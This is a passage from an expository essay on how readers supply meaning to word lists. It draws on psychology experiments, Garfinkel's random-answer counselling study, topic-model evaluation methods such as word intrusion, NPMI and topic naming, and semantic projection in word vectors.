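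Since the participants had to choose one of the two sets, their choices don't show whether they would have found a connection in a random set shown alone. Later versions present one triad at a time. In *Intuitive Judgments in Depression and the Role of Processing Fluency*, participants saw a triad such as "deep, salt, foam" (sea) or "dream, ball, book" (no planted link) for 1.5 seconds, then had two seconds to call it coherent or incoherent. *Personality, Stress, and Intuition* used 136 German triads, such as "goat, pass, green" (mountain) and "spoon, lion, ticket" (nothing in common), and left each on the screen until the participant decided.

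How often people call unrelated triads coherent roughly measures how often they find links that nobody put there. In *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process*, 19 people gave one of three answers to each triad, and the rate at which they called unrelated triads coherent did not differ reliably from the 33.3% expected from random choice. They called coherent triads coherent more often than that, even when they couldn't name the hidden word. With so few participants, the true rate for unrelated triads could have been well above or below a third.

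Some of those answers were surely guesses, since people who know that many of the triads have a solution will sometimes answer "coherent" without having any link in mind, especially under time pressure. Topolinski and Strack (2009) found in *The Architecture of Intuition* that people were more likely to call triads coherent, including unrelated ones, when the words were easier to read or had pleasant meanings. A pleasant feeling may be part of why a neighbour list seems sensible at a glance, even though it is not a relation between the words.

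Words also count as "unrelated" if the researchers knew of no common associate. Someone could still connect "dream", "ball" and "book" through Cinderella, who dreams of going to a ball and appears in many storybooks. The task would count this as an error, but links like this matter when people read a neighbour list. A wrong answer in the standard task doesn't show whether the person found a link or guessed. Researchers could find out by asking people to explain each "coherent" answer.

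### Adding what a sentence leaves out

Reading experiments come closer to testing how people relate one statement to another. In *What's New?* (1974), Haviland and Clark gave people pairs of short sentences and timed how long they took to understand the second. One pair was "We got some beer out of the trunk. The beer was warm." Another was "We checked the picnic supplies. The beer was warm." People took about 0.8 seconds to understand the second sentence in pairs like the trunk one and about 1 second in pairs like the picnic one.

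According to Haviland and Clark, "the beer" implies that the reader already knows which beer is meant, so the reader looks for it in the earlier text. The reader finds it there in the first pair but not in the picnic pair. Knowing that people take beer to picnics, the reader then assumes that these supplies included some. This assumption is a *bridging inference*, which supplies a relation ("is part of") that neither sentence states.

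Readers might have taken longer only because they hadn't just seen the word "beer". Haviland and Clark checked this with pairs such as "Andrew was especially fond of beer. The beer was warm." The word is in both sentences, but the first doesn't mention any actual beer. Readers were still slower than when the first sentence had introduced some beer.

A delay shows that readers did extra work, but not which relation they supplied. Singer and colleagues tested for a specific relation in *Validation of Causal Bridging Inferences in Discourse Understanding* (1992). Some people read that Dorothy poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and that the fire went out. Others read that she placed the bucket by the bonfire and that the fire went out. People who read the first version were faster to answer whether water extinguishes fire. They had apparently just used that fact to connect the sentences, although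 the text didn't mention it.

The bridging experiments are some of the clearest cases of readers adding a specific relation without being asked for one. But the readers had good reason to, because a writer who puts "the beer" after "the picnic supplies" expects them to connect the two, and they would misunderstand the text if they didn't. McKoon and Ratcliff argued in *Inference during Reading* (1992) that readers automatically make only the inferences they need to connect adjacent sentences, or those based on knowledge they can recall quickly. A neighbour list has no sentences to connect and no "the" to signal that one item refers back to another. The evidence on bridging therefore shows that people can relate items in a fraction of a second when they have a reason to, but not that they do so automatically when they read a list.

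### Making sense of two nouns

In English, people can put two nouns together without a word to connect them. A mountain stream is in the mountains, and a mountain magazine is about them. Gagné and Shoben (1997) found in *Influence of Thematic Relations on the Comprehension of Modifier–Noun Combinations* that people recognize phrases like "mountain cloud" as sensible more quickly than phrases like "mountain magazine". "Mountain" usually indicates location when it comes before another noun, and readers seem to try this familiar relation early.

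Readers have less information about how two words are connected when the pair is new to them. In "robin snake", an example from Edward Wisniewski's work, English word order shows that the phrase means a kind of snake, but not what robins have to do with it. In *Comprehending Complex Concepts* (1988), Gregory Murphy proposed that people think of a snake as having a diet, a habitat, a colour and so on, and look for a place where "robin" would fit. Since some snakes eat birds, readers can use "robin" to fill in the diet and take the phrase to mean a snake that eats robins.

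Readers can then suppose that the snake also climbs trees and raids nests in spring. Murphy found this kind of elaboration when he had people rate how typical various properties were of the things that phrases and their individual words describe. For example, they rated being cooked in a pie as more typical of sliced apples than of apples or sliced things in general. People infer that property from what they know about how sliced apples are used.

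Other readers take a robin snake to be a snake with a red underside. They give the snake a property of robins instead of thinking of a way the two animals interact. In *When Concepts Combine* (1997), Wisniewski distinguished these two kinds of interpretation from a third, in which people combine the two things, as when they take a "robin canary" to be a hybrid bird. He found that people are more likely to transfer a property when the two things are alike, so they tend to interpret a "zebra horse" as a horse with stripes.

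If one person takes a phrase to mean a snake that eats robins and another takes the same phrase to mean a red snake, each must have supplied part of the meaning. Researchers could test neighbour lists the same way, by asking many people how each word is related to the target. If most readers agreed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agreement could come from the list or from knowledge that all the readers share.

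"Robin snake" also gives readers more help than a neighbour list does, since the word order shows that the thing is a snake. If "robin" and "snake" appeared on the same list, a reader would have to decide whether the thing was a snake at all. A researcher who asks what a robin snake is implies that there is an answer, whereas people who came across the phrase by accident might assume it was a mistake.

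### Advice from a table of random numbers

In all these experiments, someone chose the words, even if they only picked three unrelated ones. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel instead left the answers to chance. He described the result in a 1959 conference paper, published in full sixty years later as *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 2019), and in his book *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967).

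Garfinkel recruited ten undergraduates by telling them that a psychiatry department was exploring new ways of giving advice. Each student described a personal problem to a "counsellor" in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. The counsellor, actually an experimenter, paused for a standard time before answering each question over an intercom. After each answer, the student unplugged the line and recorded comments in private. Garfinkel had set the order of the answers beforehand with a table of random numbers. Students who asked the same number of questions got the same answers in the same order.

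He printed two of the transcripts. One student was Jewish and was dating a girl who wasn't, and he thought his father disapproved. The other was struggling in physics and wondering whether to switch to mathematics. Their first nine answers were identical:

| Answer | Questions about the girlfriend | Questions about physics |
|---|---|---|
| No | Should I go on dating her? | Should I change my major? |
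| Yes | Should I talk to my father again? | Could I get the degree, given the nuclear physics course I'd have to take? |
| Yes | If he agrees but doesn't seem to mean it, should I still date her? | Could I improve my study habits? |
| Yes | Should my mother find out what he really thinks? | Do I have enough incentive? |
| No | Should I tell her about the trouble at home? | Could I study at home? |
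| No | If we planned to marry, should I ask her to convert? | Should I study at school every evening? |
| Yes | Should we bring up our children in a neutral religion? | Should I use the campus library? |
| No | Should we move away from our parents? | Could I develop good enough study habits? |
| No | Should we tell the children about the difference, or let them think we had always shared a religion? | Do you still think I could get the degree? |

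One student took the same nine words as advice about his family, and the other took them as advice about his degree. Nearly all of the content came from the students' own questions. For instance, when the counsellor said "no" to studying at school, the physics student reported, "He says I shouldn't come to school and study." Garfinkel found that students very commonly credited the counsellor with thoughts from their own questions.

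The students also found ways to interpret answers that contradicted each other or didn't fit the question. One student's first answer was against dating the girl and his third was in favour of it. He said he was surprised, and suggested that the counsellor perhaps didn't know what his father was like. His ninth question offered two choices, so the "no" he received couldn't answer it, but he said he rather agreed and that the children should be told. The physics student was told that he could improve his study habits and, five questions later, that he couldn't develop good ones. He treated the later answer as a reason to reconsider the degree.

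All ten students got through the exchange without difficulty and reported receiving advice. Garfinkel describes students who waited for later answers to clear up earlier ones, or who changed their minds about what they had asked. Some suspected a trick and took the answers as part of a deception, but their suspicion tended to fade when an answer made sense. Students found it hard to grasp that the answers had been random. The student with the girlfriend said afterwards, "I heard what I wanted to hear in most of the situations". He also thought the counsellor had understood his situation.

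### Weaknesses and later versions

Garfinkel's experiment has obvious faults. It had only ten participants and he describes no control group, so nobody can tell whether students would have reacted differently to a counsellor who was listening. He printed two of the ten transcripts and summarised the rest with words like "typically" and "many", without counts. The procedure also pushed students to make sense of the answers by having them comment on each one and then sum up the exchange. They had to ask questions that could be answered either yes or no, so they would rarely have heard an absurd answer.

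The students also had good reason to trust the answers and look for a sensible meaning in them, since Garfinkel had told them that a person in training would answer as well as he could. People might not put as much effort into answers that they knew came from a machine. Garfinkel called the procedure a demonstration and wrote that he had designed it to exaggerate how people normally interpret things. It shows that people can find advice in random answers, but not how often they do so outside a laboratory.

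Peter McHugh, who played the counsellor, based his book *Defining the Situation* (1968) on further sessions of the same kind. Garfinkel tried out ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced its replies from a script, and a similar program called LYRIC. These trial runs didn't repeat the counselling procedure, and in several he was trying to make the program break down.

More recent work has mostly borrowed the idea. In *Large language models in everyday life*, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2024) call the spread of language models possibly the greatest natural experiment in human sense-making since Garfinkel's. They propose studying records of chatbot conversations to see how users come to treat a program as knowledgeable. These records could show what people do in ordinary use, when nobody asks them to comment on each reply. But a chatbot's replies aren't random, so researchers can't use the records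 to separate what the user supplied from what the model supplied.

*Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (UC Merced, 2024) describes an experiment in which a robot gave random advice on simulated life-or-death decisions. About two-thirds of participants changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them, even though the researchers had warned them that it had limited abilities and could be wrong. So random advice can influence people who know it comes from a machine. However, the experiment measured decisions, and people can give in to a robot without working out what it meant.

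A better test would put a chatbot in the counsellor's place and give half of the participants its real answers and the other half random ones. The difference in how sensible the two groups found the advice would measure how much the model contributed. If there were no difference, the readers would be supplying nearly all of the meaning.

### Why readers' reactions can't show what a model lacks

Garfinkel knew the answers were empty from having used a table of random numbers, not from the students. A wise counsellor could have given the same answers, just as a historian of Greek art could have written the "statue" list.

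A little probability makes the point more exact. Suppose someone wants to know whether a source has knowledge or is answering at random, and the only evidence is that a reader found its answers sensible. This evidence should multiply the odds in favour of knowledge by

P(sensible | knowledge) / P(sensible | random)

All ten of Garfinkel's students found advice in random answers. The sample is small, but a true rate much below 74% is unlikely, because even at 74% all ten would do so only about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A knowledgeable source's answers can't seem sensible more than 100% of the time, so under these conditions they are probably at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as likely to seem sensible as random ones. Finding the answers sensible is therefore weak evidence that anyone in the next room knew anything. It would be evidence of ignorance only if people found a knowledgeable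 source's answers sensible less often than random ones.

Researchers studying a language model have no table of random numbers to consult, so they have to examine the model itself. False memory shows why studying readers' behaviour is a poor substitute. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) put Roediger and McDermott's 24 lists through a model that turns words into vectors. In each cluster, the absent word fell among the studied words, while unrelated words lay clearly apart. With a similarity threshold just strict enough to reject every unrelated word, the system accepted the absent word for 14 of the 24 lists (0.583). Readers supply "sleep", but a program can also find it from the vectors of the other words.

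The closeness of this rate to the human 55%, which *The Geometry of Forgetting* emphasizes, is probably a coincidence. The human figure is for recall, and in the same experiment people falsely *recognized* the absent words more often, 72% to 81% of the time. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) ran the lists through another memory system with different vectors and got 20.8%, or 5 of 24 lists. The position of the absent word among the others is better evidence than the rate, which depends on the vectors and on where researchers set the threshold.

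Language models that do the task rarely make the mistake people make. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), models read the lists, then answered with one letter for words that had been on them and another for words that hadn't. Smaller models did worse on the absent words, but larger ones were nearly perfect. The language models in *The Price of Meaning* made no such errors, which the paper attributes to explicit reasoning. It adds that people, unlike the models, have no external record of what they studied. A model that can look back at the list can check that "sleep" isn't there, even if it closely connects "sleep" with "bed".

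## Studies of people reading topic-model word lists

Psychologists mostly wrote their own lists, so their experiments reveal little about how people read lists that a program produces. Researchers who use topic models have had to study this directly. A topic model sorts the words of a text collection into groups, which people then name. It also records how it applied each group to the documents, so anyone with the documents can compare a reader's interpretation with what the program did, which isn't possible with the "statue" list alone.

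### How a group of words gets a name

Goldstone and Underwood, in *What Can Topic Models of PMLA Teach Us*, describe a topic as a distribution of words, and each document as a mixture of topics in different proportions. The most influential topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, which dates from 2003. The analyst decides how many topics there will be. One common version of the program then assigns every word in every document to a topic at random, and goes through the words many times to improve on this. Each time, it reassigns a word to a topic with a probability roughly proportional to

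(share of the document already in the topic) × (share of the topic made up of that word)

Suppose 60% of a film review is currently in topic A and 10% in topic B, and the word "star" makes up 2% of topic A but only 0.1% of topic B. Multiplying the two percentages for each topic gives 0.012 for A and 0.0001 for B, so the program is 120 times as likely to put "star" in A as in B. After many passes, words that tend to occur in the same documents end up in the same topics.

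A topic can include thousands of words, so analysts usually print only the most probable ones. One topic from *New York Times* articles began with play, film, movie, theater, production, star, director and stage. Most people would call it something like "film and theatre", a name they supply themselves. Like a neighbour list, the output doesn't show how the words are related, and it also has no target word to relate them to.

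Analysts need to name topics because they use them as measurements. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, give the example of a topic that women in a legislature discuss more than men do. The meaning of that finding depends on whether the topic is "healthcare" or "reproductive rights", and the top words often suit both labels.

### Picking out the intruder

For years, researchers judged topic models mainly by how well they predicted the words of new documents, and assumed that people would find the topics meaningful. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested this assumption with a task they called word intrusion. A reader sees six words in random order and has to pick the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic, and the sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another.

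In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple", because the other five are animals. In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", no five words go together, so people more or less guess. The triads in the psychologists' coherence experiments came from researchers, but here the model determines both the list and the right answer. A topic's score, which Chang and colleagues call model precision, is the share of readers who pick the intruder:

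model precision = (readers who pick the intruder) / (all readers)

If six of eight readers pick it, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. A reader who guesses has a 1 in 6 chance, or about 0.17. Eight people guessing independently would get six or more right only about once in 2,300 tries, so a score of 0.75 is good evidence that readers saw something in the list.

Chang and colleagues compared LDA with an older model, probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), and a newer one, the correlated topic model (CTM), which allows for topics that tend to occur together. They trained each on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and on 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. They removed proper nouns because readers in early trials had needed too much encyclopedic knowledge. The readers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Eight workers did each job, which consisted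 of ten tasks and paid 7 to 15 cents.

Most of the averages lay between about 0.65 and 0.80, so readers usually found the intruder. LDA generally had the best scores. CTM had the worst, although it was usually the best at predicting the words of documents held back from training. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, for example, it gave those words a probability about 4% higher, on average, than LDA did. Models with more topics also tended to predict better but make less sense to readers.

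Chang and colleagues mention that readers may have done worse on CTM because the intruders were harder to spot, not because the topics were less meaningful. CTM finds topics that go together, so the intruder may have come from a closely related topic. Models that predict better also don't always have less meaningful topics. Ying and colleagues later fitted five models to US senators' Facebook posts and showed readers four sets of four words, with one set from a different topic. The model with 100 topics predicted best, and readers also did best on it, finding the odd set nearly 85% of the time.

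One topic in the 2009 study scored badly even though its readers agreed almost perfectly with one another. Its top words were committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis, and seven of the eight readers picked "taxis" as the intruder. ("Taxes" would have fitted well, so the word may be a processing error, though Chang and colleagues don't suggest this.) The readers had seen a political theme and rejected a word that the model had included in the topic. So a low score can mean that readers saw no theme, or that they all saw one that one of the model's own words didn't fit.

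### Matching topics to a document

Word intrusion involves only the lists, but a second task, topic intrusion, also involves documents. Chang and colleagues showed people the title and opening sentences of a document, along with four topics, each represented by its eight top words. Three were the topics the model had given the most weight in that document, and the fourth was one it had given little weight. Readers had to pick the topic that didn't belong.

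Here the scoring allowed for near misses. If a reader chose wrongly, the penalty depended on how prominent the model considered the chosen topic:

score = average of log(share of the true intruder / share of the topic chosen)

A reader who chooses correctly scores log(1) = 0, the best possible score. Suppose the true intruder has a 1% share of the document, and six of eight readers choose it while the other two choose a topic with a 20% share. Those two each score log(0.01/0.20), or about −3, so the average for all eight is about −0.75.

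LDA and pLSI again generally did better than CTM. Readers' judgments matched the model's topic assignments closely for the Wikipedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, and poorly for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce. Chang and colleagues concluded that people can link a document to the same topics as the model does, and that this supports using topics to explore and search collections.

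Topic intrusion provides better evidence about the model than word intrusion does, because it involves the topics the model assigned to real documents. But neither task requires readers to name a topic, so two people can both pick the right answer with quite different names in mind.

Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, illustrate the gap with two topics that other researchers had found in survey answers about immigration. The two ten-word lists share five words, including "deport", "illegal" and "person" (some in shortened form). Those researchers named one topic "Crime, small amount of jail time, then deportation" and the other "No prison, deportation". An intruder such as "apple" would stand out equally well in both lists, but finding it would not show whether the names were right. The "No prison, deportation" list includes "prison", "serve", "time" and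 "sentence", so someone who saw only that list might well have given the topic the opposite name.

### Scoring coherence without readers

Paying readers is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a formula that would give similar results. The usual choice is normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

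NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

P(a) is the share of short stretches of text, often ten words long, that contain word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. If each word occurs in 1% of the stretches and both occur together in 0.5%, the score is log(50) / −log(0.005), or about 0.74. A pair scores 0 if its words occur together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always occur together. A topic's coherence score combines the scores of all the pairs among its top words.

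A 2014 study by Lau and others found that co-occurrence scores such as NPMI correlated with human judgements, and developers of topic models then largely stopped using human judges. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) examined 40 papers on neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models had, but none had tested this systematically on people. Hoyle and colleagues doubted the scores because neural topic models often use word vectors, which are closely related to co-occurrence scores, so a model could score well while doing little to help a user understand the documents.

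The researchers trained LDA and two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with 50 topics each, and sampled 40 topics from each collection. At least 15 online workers judged each topic by word intrusion, and at least 15 rated how related its words were on a scale from 1 to 3. Dirichlet-VAE, one of the neural models, scored clearly highest on NPMI, an automated measure of coherence, but the human judgments didn't clearly favour any model. Dirichlet-VAE did better on word intrusion, where the three models averaged 0.7 to 0.8, and LDA did better on the ratings, where they averaged 2.5 to 2.8.

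Across topics, the automated scores correlated with the human scores at 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the automated score and the reference text. To test how misleading the automated scores could be, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as rival models. About a fifth of the differences that even the best automated scores detected corresponded to no meaningful difference in human judgement.

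But the readers were not a perfect standard either. Two of the *New York Times* topics were

- bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market, listed, kitchen, broker, weeks
- condolences, mourns, mourn, board_of_directors, heartfelt, deepest, esteemed

For both topics, only 23% of people found the intruder, not far above the 17% expected from guessing. Yet the model had grouped the words sensibly, since the topics correspond to property listings and paid death notices, which the newspaper printed in large numbers. Readers who didn't have those pages in mind couldn't see why "taxes" belonged with "bedroom". Their missing knowledge made the two lists look less meaningful than they were, the opposite of Lake and Murphy's account, in which readers make a list look more meaningful than the model behind it. People also rated the death-notice words 2.6 out of 3 for relatedness, so readers can find a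 list coherent and still fail to tell which word is out of place.

Readers' knowledge matters even more in specialised fields. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, had ten philosophy students judge topics that six kinds of topic model produced from 16,917 articles in the philosophy of science. Here too, intrusion results and automated coherence did not always agree. In a new task, students saw eight words and judged whether they came from one topic or two similar ones. Their answers seemed to correlate with a simple automated measure of how few top words a model's topics share. Some automated scores may therefore be better substitutes for readers' judgments than others, but this result is tentative because only five students did each task.

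### Testing names against documents

None of this tests the name that an analyst gives a topic. Ying and colleagues reviewed the 20 articles that used topic models in three leading political science journals between January 2018 and January 2021. Nineteen printed lists of top words, and more than half of the 20 offered readers no other evidence of what the topics meant. Five reported a check designed for the particular study, such as comparing a topic's rise and fall with outside events. (The review covers only what the articles reported, and many researchers probably read documents without describing it.)

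Ying and colleagues then tested names directly, using the 100-topic model of senators' Facebook posts. Members of the team named each topic after studying its words and 50 typical posts, while research assistants named the topics from the words alone. The team kept ten topics on domestic policy and ten on military or international matters. The assistants wrote "Working Class" where the team wrote "Equal Pay for Women", "Economy" for "Student Loan/Debt", and "Military Affairs" for "Military Sexual Assault". The ten most probable words of another topic were health, care, access, affordable, services, coverage, healthcare, medicaid, mental and medicare. The team called it "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights", although none of those words is specifically about reproductive rights.

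Workers on Mechanical Turk then read a post on domestic policy and four topic names. In one test, three of the names were for the post's most prominent topics, and the workers had to pick the one that wasn't. In the other, they had to pick the name that suited the post best. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in either test.

| Test | Wrong answers came from | Names based on posts and words | Names based on words alone |
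|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the name that doesn't belong | Domestic topics | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Pick the name that doesn't belong | Military or international topics | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Pick the best name | Domestic topics | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Pick the best name | Military or international topics | 96.4% | 91.8% |

(In the first test, the "wrong answer" is the intruding name that workers were supposed to find.)

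With names based on words alone, people could tell a post about domestic policy from one about the armed forces. They were much worse at telling one domestic issue from another, which is often the distinction a study depends on. Even with the better names, they got this wrong about a fifth to a third of the time, and Ying and colleagues advise caution about such fine distinctions.

Reading the posts may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers wrote one set of names and their assistants the other, and the topics were those on which the researchers had agreed most. It is also unclear from a wrong answer whether the name was poor, the model assigned the post to an odd topic, or the post was about several things. Ying and colleagues add that there is no agreed passing mark, since harder documents produce lower scores however good the names are.

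Still, these tests compare a reader's interpretation with what the program did, since the workers judged whether the names fitted the posts the program had assigned to each topic.

### The dispute over top words

Some humanities scholars had already objected to naming topics from their top words. In *Words Alone*, Schmidt (2013) made the problem visible by running a topic model on data that can be mapped. He used the digitized logs of about 11,000 voyages by nineteenth-century American ships, treating each voyage as a document and each day's latitude and longitude as a word.

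In Schmidt's model with nine topics, one topic looked at first like the route between the eastern United States and England. Seven of its ten most frequent positions lay on that route, and Schmidt writes that he might have called it "transatlantic shipping". When he plotted every position in the topic, he found that a large part of it was whaling grounds in the Pacific, none of which were among the top ten. A word intrusion test could not have revealed this, because it also uses only the top of the list.

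Schmidt's second example was closer to ordinary use. He trained a 125-topic model on some 3,500 articles from *PMLA*, a journal of literary scholarship. One topic began with "grant state twain language foreign bs teachers", which suggests education and the nation in the late nineteenth century. He then split the topic's words by date, at 1959. The earlier half began with "grant state bs ba teachers language" and seemed to concern universities founded on land grants. The later half began with "twain language mark clemens foreign" and seemed to concern Mark Twain, whose real name was Samuel Clemens. The word "grant" may have helped join the two subjects, since it could come from "land-grant" or from Ulysses Grant, whose memoirs Twain helped publish.

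A scholar who had charted this topic over time under a single name would have treated two subjects as one. Schmidt warns that an explanation is always available, because "everything is connected, somehow". Garfinkel's students could likewise find a reason for whatever answer they got.

Schmidt acknowledges that his examples favoured his case. Positions at sea are not language, he used the program's default settings, and he chose the *PMLA* topic because it was one of the worst. With 25 topics instead of nine, the model separated several whaling grounds quite well.

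Gillings and Hardie (2023), in *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis*, made a more direct comparison. They named the topics of two models first by "eyeballing" the top words and then by closely reading sample texts. Eyeballing produced incomplete or incorrect names, which also depended a good deal on the analysts' specialist knowledge and on whether common words like "the" had been left in. This agrees with the result from the Facebook posts, though in both studies the names were judged against another human reading.

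Shadrova (2021), in *Topic models do not model topics*, argues that usually nobody can verify a theme from outside. In the humanities, a theme is part of the finding itself. Other scholars accept it because of the argument that supports it, and a topic model provides no such argument. This seems too strong as an objection to names in general. Whether a post is "about" student debt may be a matter of interpretation, but a name that misled most readers about which posts it covered would be bad on any interpretation.

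People who use topic models accept much of this criticism. Goldstone and Underwood separately built several models of the journal *PMLA*, using different software, numbers of topics and lists of common words to ignore. Their results "overlapped in places and diverged in places", but both concluded that the method could reveal otherwise invisible trends in literary scholarship. They also advised interpreting a model as a whole instead of relying on single topics. Schmidt replies that a topic can be too large a unit as well as too small, so scholars also need to check the individual words in it.

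The two sides disagree less about what topics are good for. Schmidt agrees that topic models give a good overview of a large collection and help people find things in it. If the program misfiles a document, a person browsing skips it. He mainly objects to using topics as published evidence, because a reader who knows the subject but not the method can't easily see what went wrong. For that use, it also matters whether a topic reappears when the program is run again. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) found that LDA was considerably more stable than newer neural models, although it notes that stability alone doesn't make an analysis valuable.

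### One list, several names

Hingmire and colleagues recorded what readers add when they name a topic. They showed each of 36 people the top 25 words of five topics and asked them to name each topic and explain their reasoning. Twelve people saw topics from research papers on language technology, 14 from US Senate speeches and 10 from questions about software design.

One list from the Senate speeches began with "freedom", "religious", "american", "history", "rights" and "government", and had "cuba" and "cuban" further down. One participant started from the first two words, named the topic "Religious Freedom in American Government" and wasn't sure that the Cuban words belonged. Another started from "cuban", "war" and "freedom", named it "Spanish-American War" and was confused by the words about religion. Each had focused on a few words and interpreted the rest to fit them. The speeches dated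 from 2015 to 2017, when the United States was restoring relations with Cuba, so most of them were probably not about a war fought in 1898.

Hingmire and colleagues had told the participants those dates, but some still read later events into the lists. The participants took part in spring 2024, and one named a topic about Russia and foreign policy "Ukraine and Russian Conflict", referring to the war then under way. Another explained the same list by citing Ukraine's efforts to join NATO, though the word "NATO" wasn't on it.

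These are some of the clearest records of readers adding to a program's list, because the participants wrote down what they had added. They don't show how common such additions are. Only one researcher sorted the 180 explanations into themes, and asking people for reasons may have encouraged them to invent some. Different names for a topic can also both be right. One person called another topic "BERT" and a second called it "Large language models", which differ only in how general they are.

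### Language models as readers

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of human readers for intrusion tests and coherence ratings. Prouteau and colleagues mention 2025 work by Yang and others as part of this shift. In studies comparing the models with people, agreement has varied with the task.

Hingmire and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate how related each topic's words were. It gave the "freedom" topic 3 out of 3, although participants' assessments of that topic agreed poorly. Across the 15 topics, its scores were if anything lower where people found the words more connected, but the correlations (from −0.13 to −0.61) were not statistically significant. On a five-point scale, it gave nearly every topic about a 4. GPT-3.5 was already old by then, and current models might do better, but a single rating would still hide differences in how people read the same list.

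Language models did much better when they could read documents too. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) gave people and several language models 15 top words and seven documents from a topic. Each person or model named the topic, then judged how well seven more documents fitted that name. The topics came from Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills in the US Congress. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from an individual human participant.

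How much this means depends on how well people agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between people's judgements of fit averaged 0.55 to 0.71 for the Wikipedia topics, depending on the topic model, but only 0.31 to 0.37 for the bills. When people disagree as much as they did about the bills, it is not very hard for a model to pass for one of them. For a topic that began with act, consumer, credit, employee and card, GPT-4o and three people gave the labels "Labor and Employment Legislation", "Individual Protection Laws", "Labor Laws and Protections" and "Proposed employee protections", none of which mentions credit.

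*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) sorted summaries of people's conversations with chatbots using TopicGPT, which has a language model find and name the topics. Human judges saw five summaries from one topic and one from another, and found the intruder 93% to 98% of the time. This is well above the usual 70% to 80% for word lists, but whole summaries give a reader far more information than single words. The judges also compared the summaries only with one another, so the result supports the grouping but not the names.

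When a language model and a person choose the same name for a list, they may be drawing on the same general knowledge, since the model learned from text that people wrote. The same doubt applies to the labels that language models write for features inside other networks. *ProxAnn* helps with this because Hoyle and colleagues also compared the judgements of how well each document fit a name with the topic model's own ranking of how strongly each document belonged to the topic. If the documents that best fit the name are also the ones the topic model ranked highest, the name describes something the topic model did.

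## Tests of what the models themselves represent

A topic model records which documents it assigned to each topic, so people can check the name a reader gives a topic against those documents. Word vectors come with no such record. To test whether a model represents the relations that its neighbour lists leave out, researchers do arithmetic on the vectors, measure activations inside the network as it runs, or ask the model questions.

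The invented vectors for "horse" (2, 2, 1), "pony" (2, 1, 2) and "saddle" (1, 2, 2) show how arithmetic can succeed where a list fails. Pony and saddle tie on cosine with horse, but an analyst can also measure how far each word lies along some direction d. Mathematicians call this projecting the word's vector, w, onto d:

projection of w onto d = (w · d) / |d|

The vector d = (−1, 1, 0) has length √2. Pony scores (−2 + 1)/√2 = −0.71, horse scores (−2 + 2)/√2 = 0, and saddle scores (−1 + 2)/√2 = +0.71. Pony and saddle now lie on opposite sides of horse.

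If an analyst calls this line "animal to equipment", both the name and the direction are the analyst's choices. The direction (−1, 1, 0) is the vector for saddle minus the vector for pony, so it had to separate the two words. Subtraction will separate any two words whose vectors differ, however little the difference matters. The name would be justified only if the line also put donkeys and mules on pony's side, and bridles and stirrups on saddle's.

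### Scales from small to big

Grand, Blank and colleagues ran this kind of test on real vectors in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022). They started from the observation that people compare things in more than one way. Dolphins and alligators are about the same size, but alligators are much more dangerous, and a single cosine between the two words' vectors can't express both facts.

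To make a scale for size, they took three words for each end (large, big and huge; small, little and tiny), subtracted each small word's vector from each big word's, and averaged the nine differences. They then projected the vectors for animal names onto this average to score each animal's size. They did the same with other features, such as danger, wetness and wealth, and other categories, such as clothes, cities and mythological creatures. For each of 52 combinations of category and feature, 25 people rated the same items by moving a slider from 0 to 100. The vectors came from GloVe, which builds them from counts of how often words appear near each other, here in 42 billion words of web text.

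The correlations between the projections and people's ratings had a median of 0.47 and ranged from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender. Given two items from a category, the projection put them in the same order as people did 65% of the time in the median experiment. Chance would give 50%, and two halves of the human group agreed 88% of the time. The vectors therefore contain information about these features, but with large gaps.

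This information was in the difference between the words for the two ends of a scale, such as "big" and "small", so a neighbour list would have missed most of it. When the researchers projected the items onto the words for only one end, the median correlation fell to 0.06, and measuring each item's cosine with those words did even worse. Judging GloVe by which animals were close to "big" would have suggested that it contained almost nothing about size.

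Extreme items such as whales and mice might have produced the correlations by themselves, since writers often call whales big and mice small. To check, the researchers removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 32 experiments with statistically significant results. The median correlation in those experiments dropped from 0.61 to 0.47, but people also agreed less with one another about the remaining items.

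Projection can also capture one-way relations such as "is bigger than", which cosine similarity cannot because it is symmetric. For example, "elephant" can score higher than "mouse" on the size scale.

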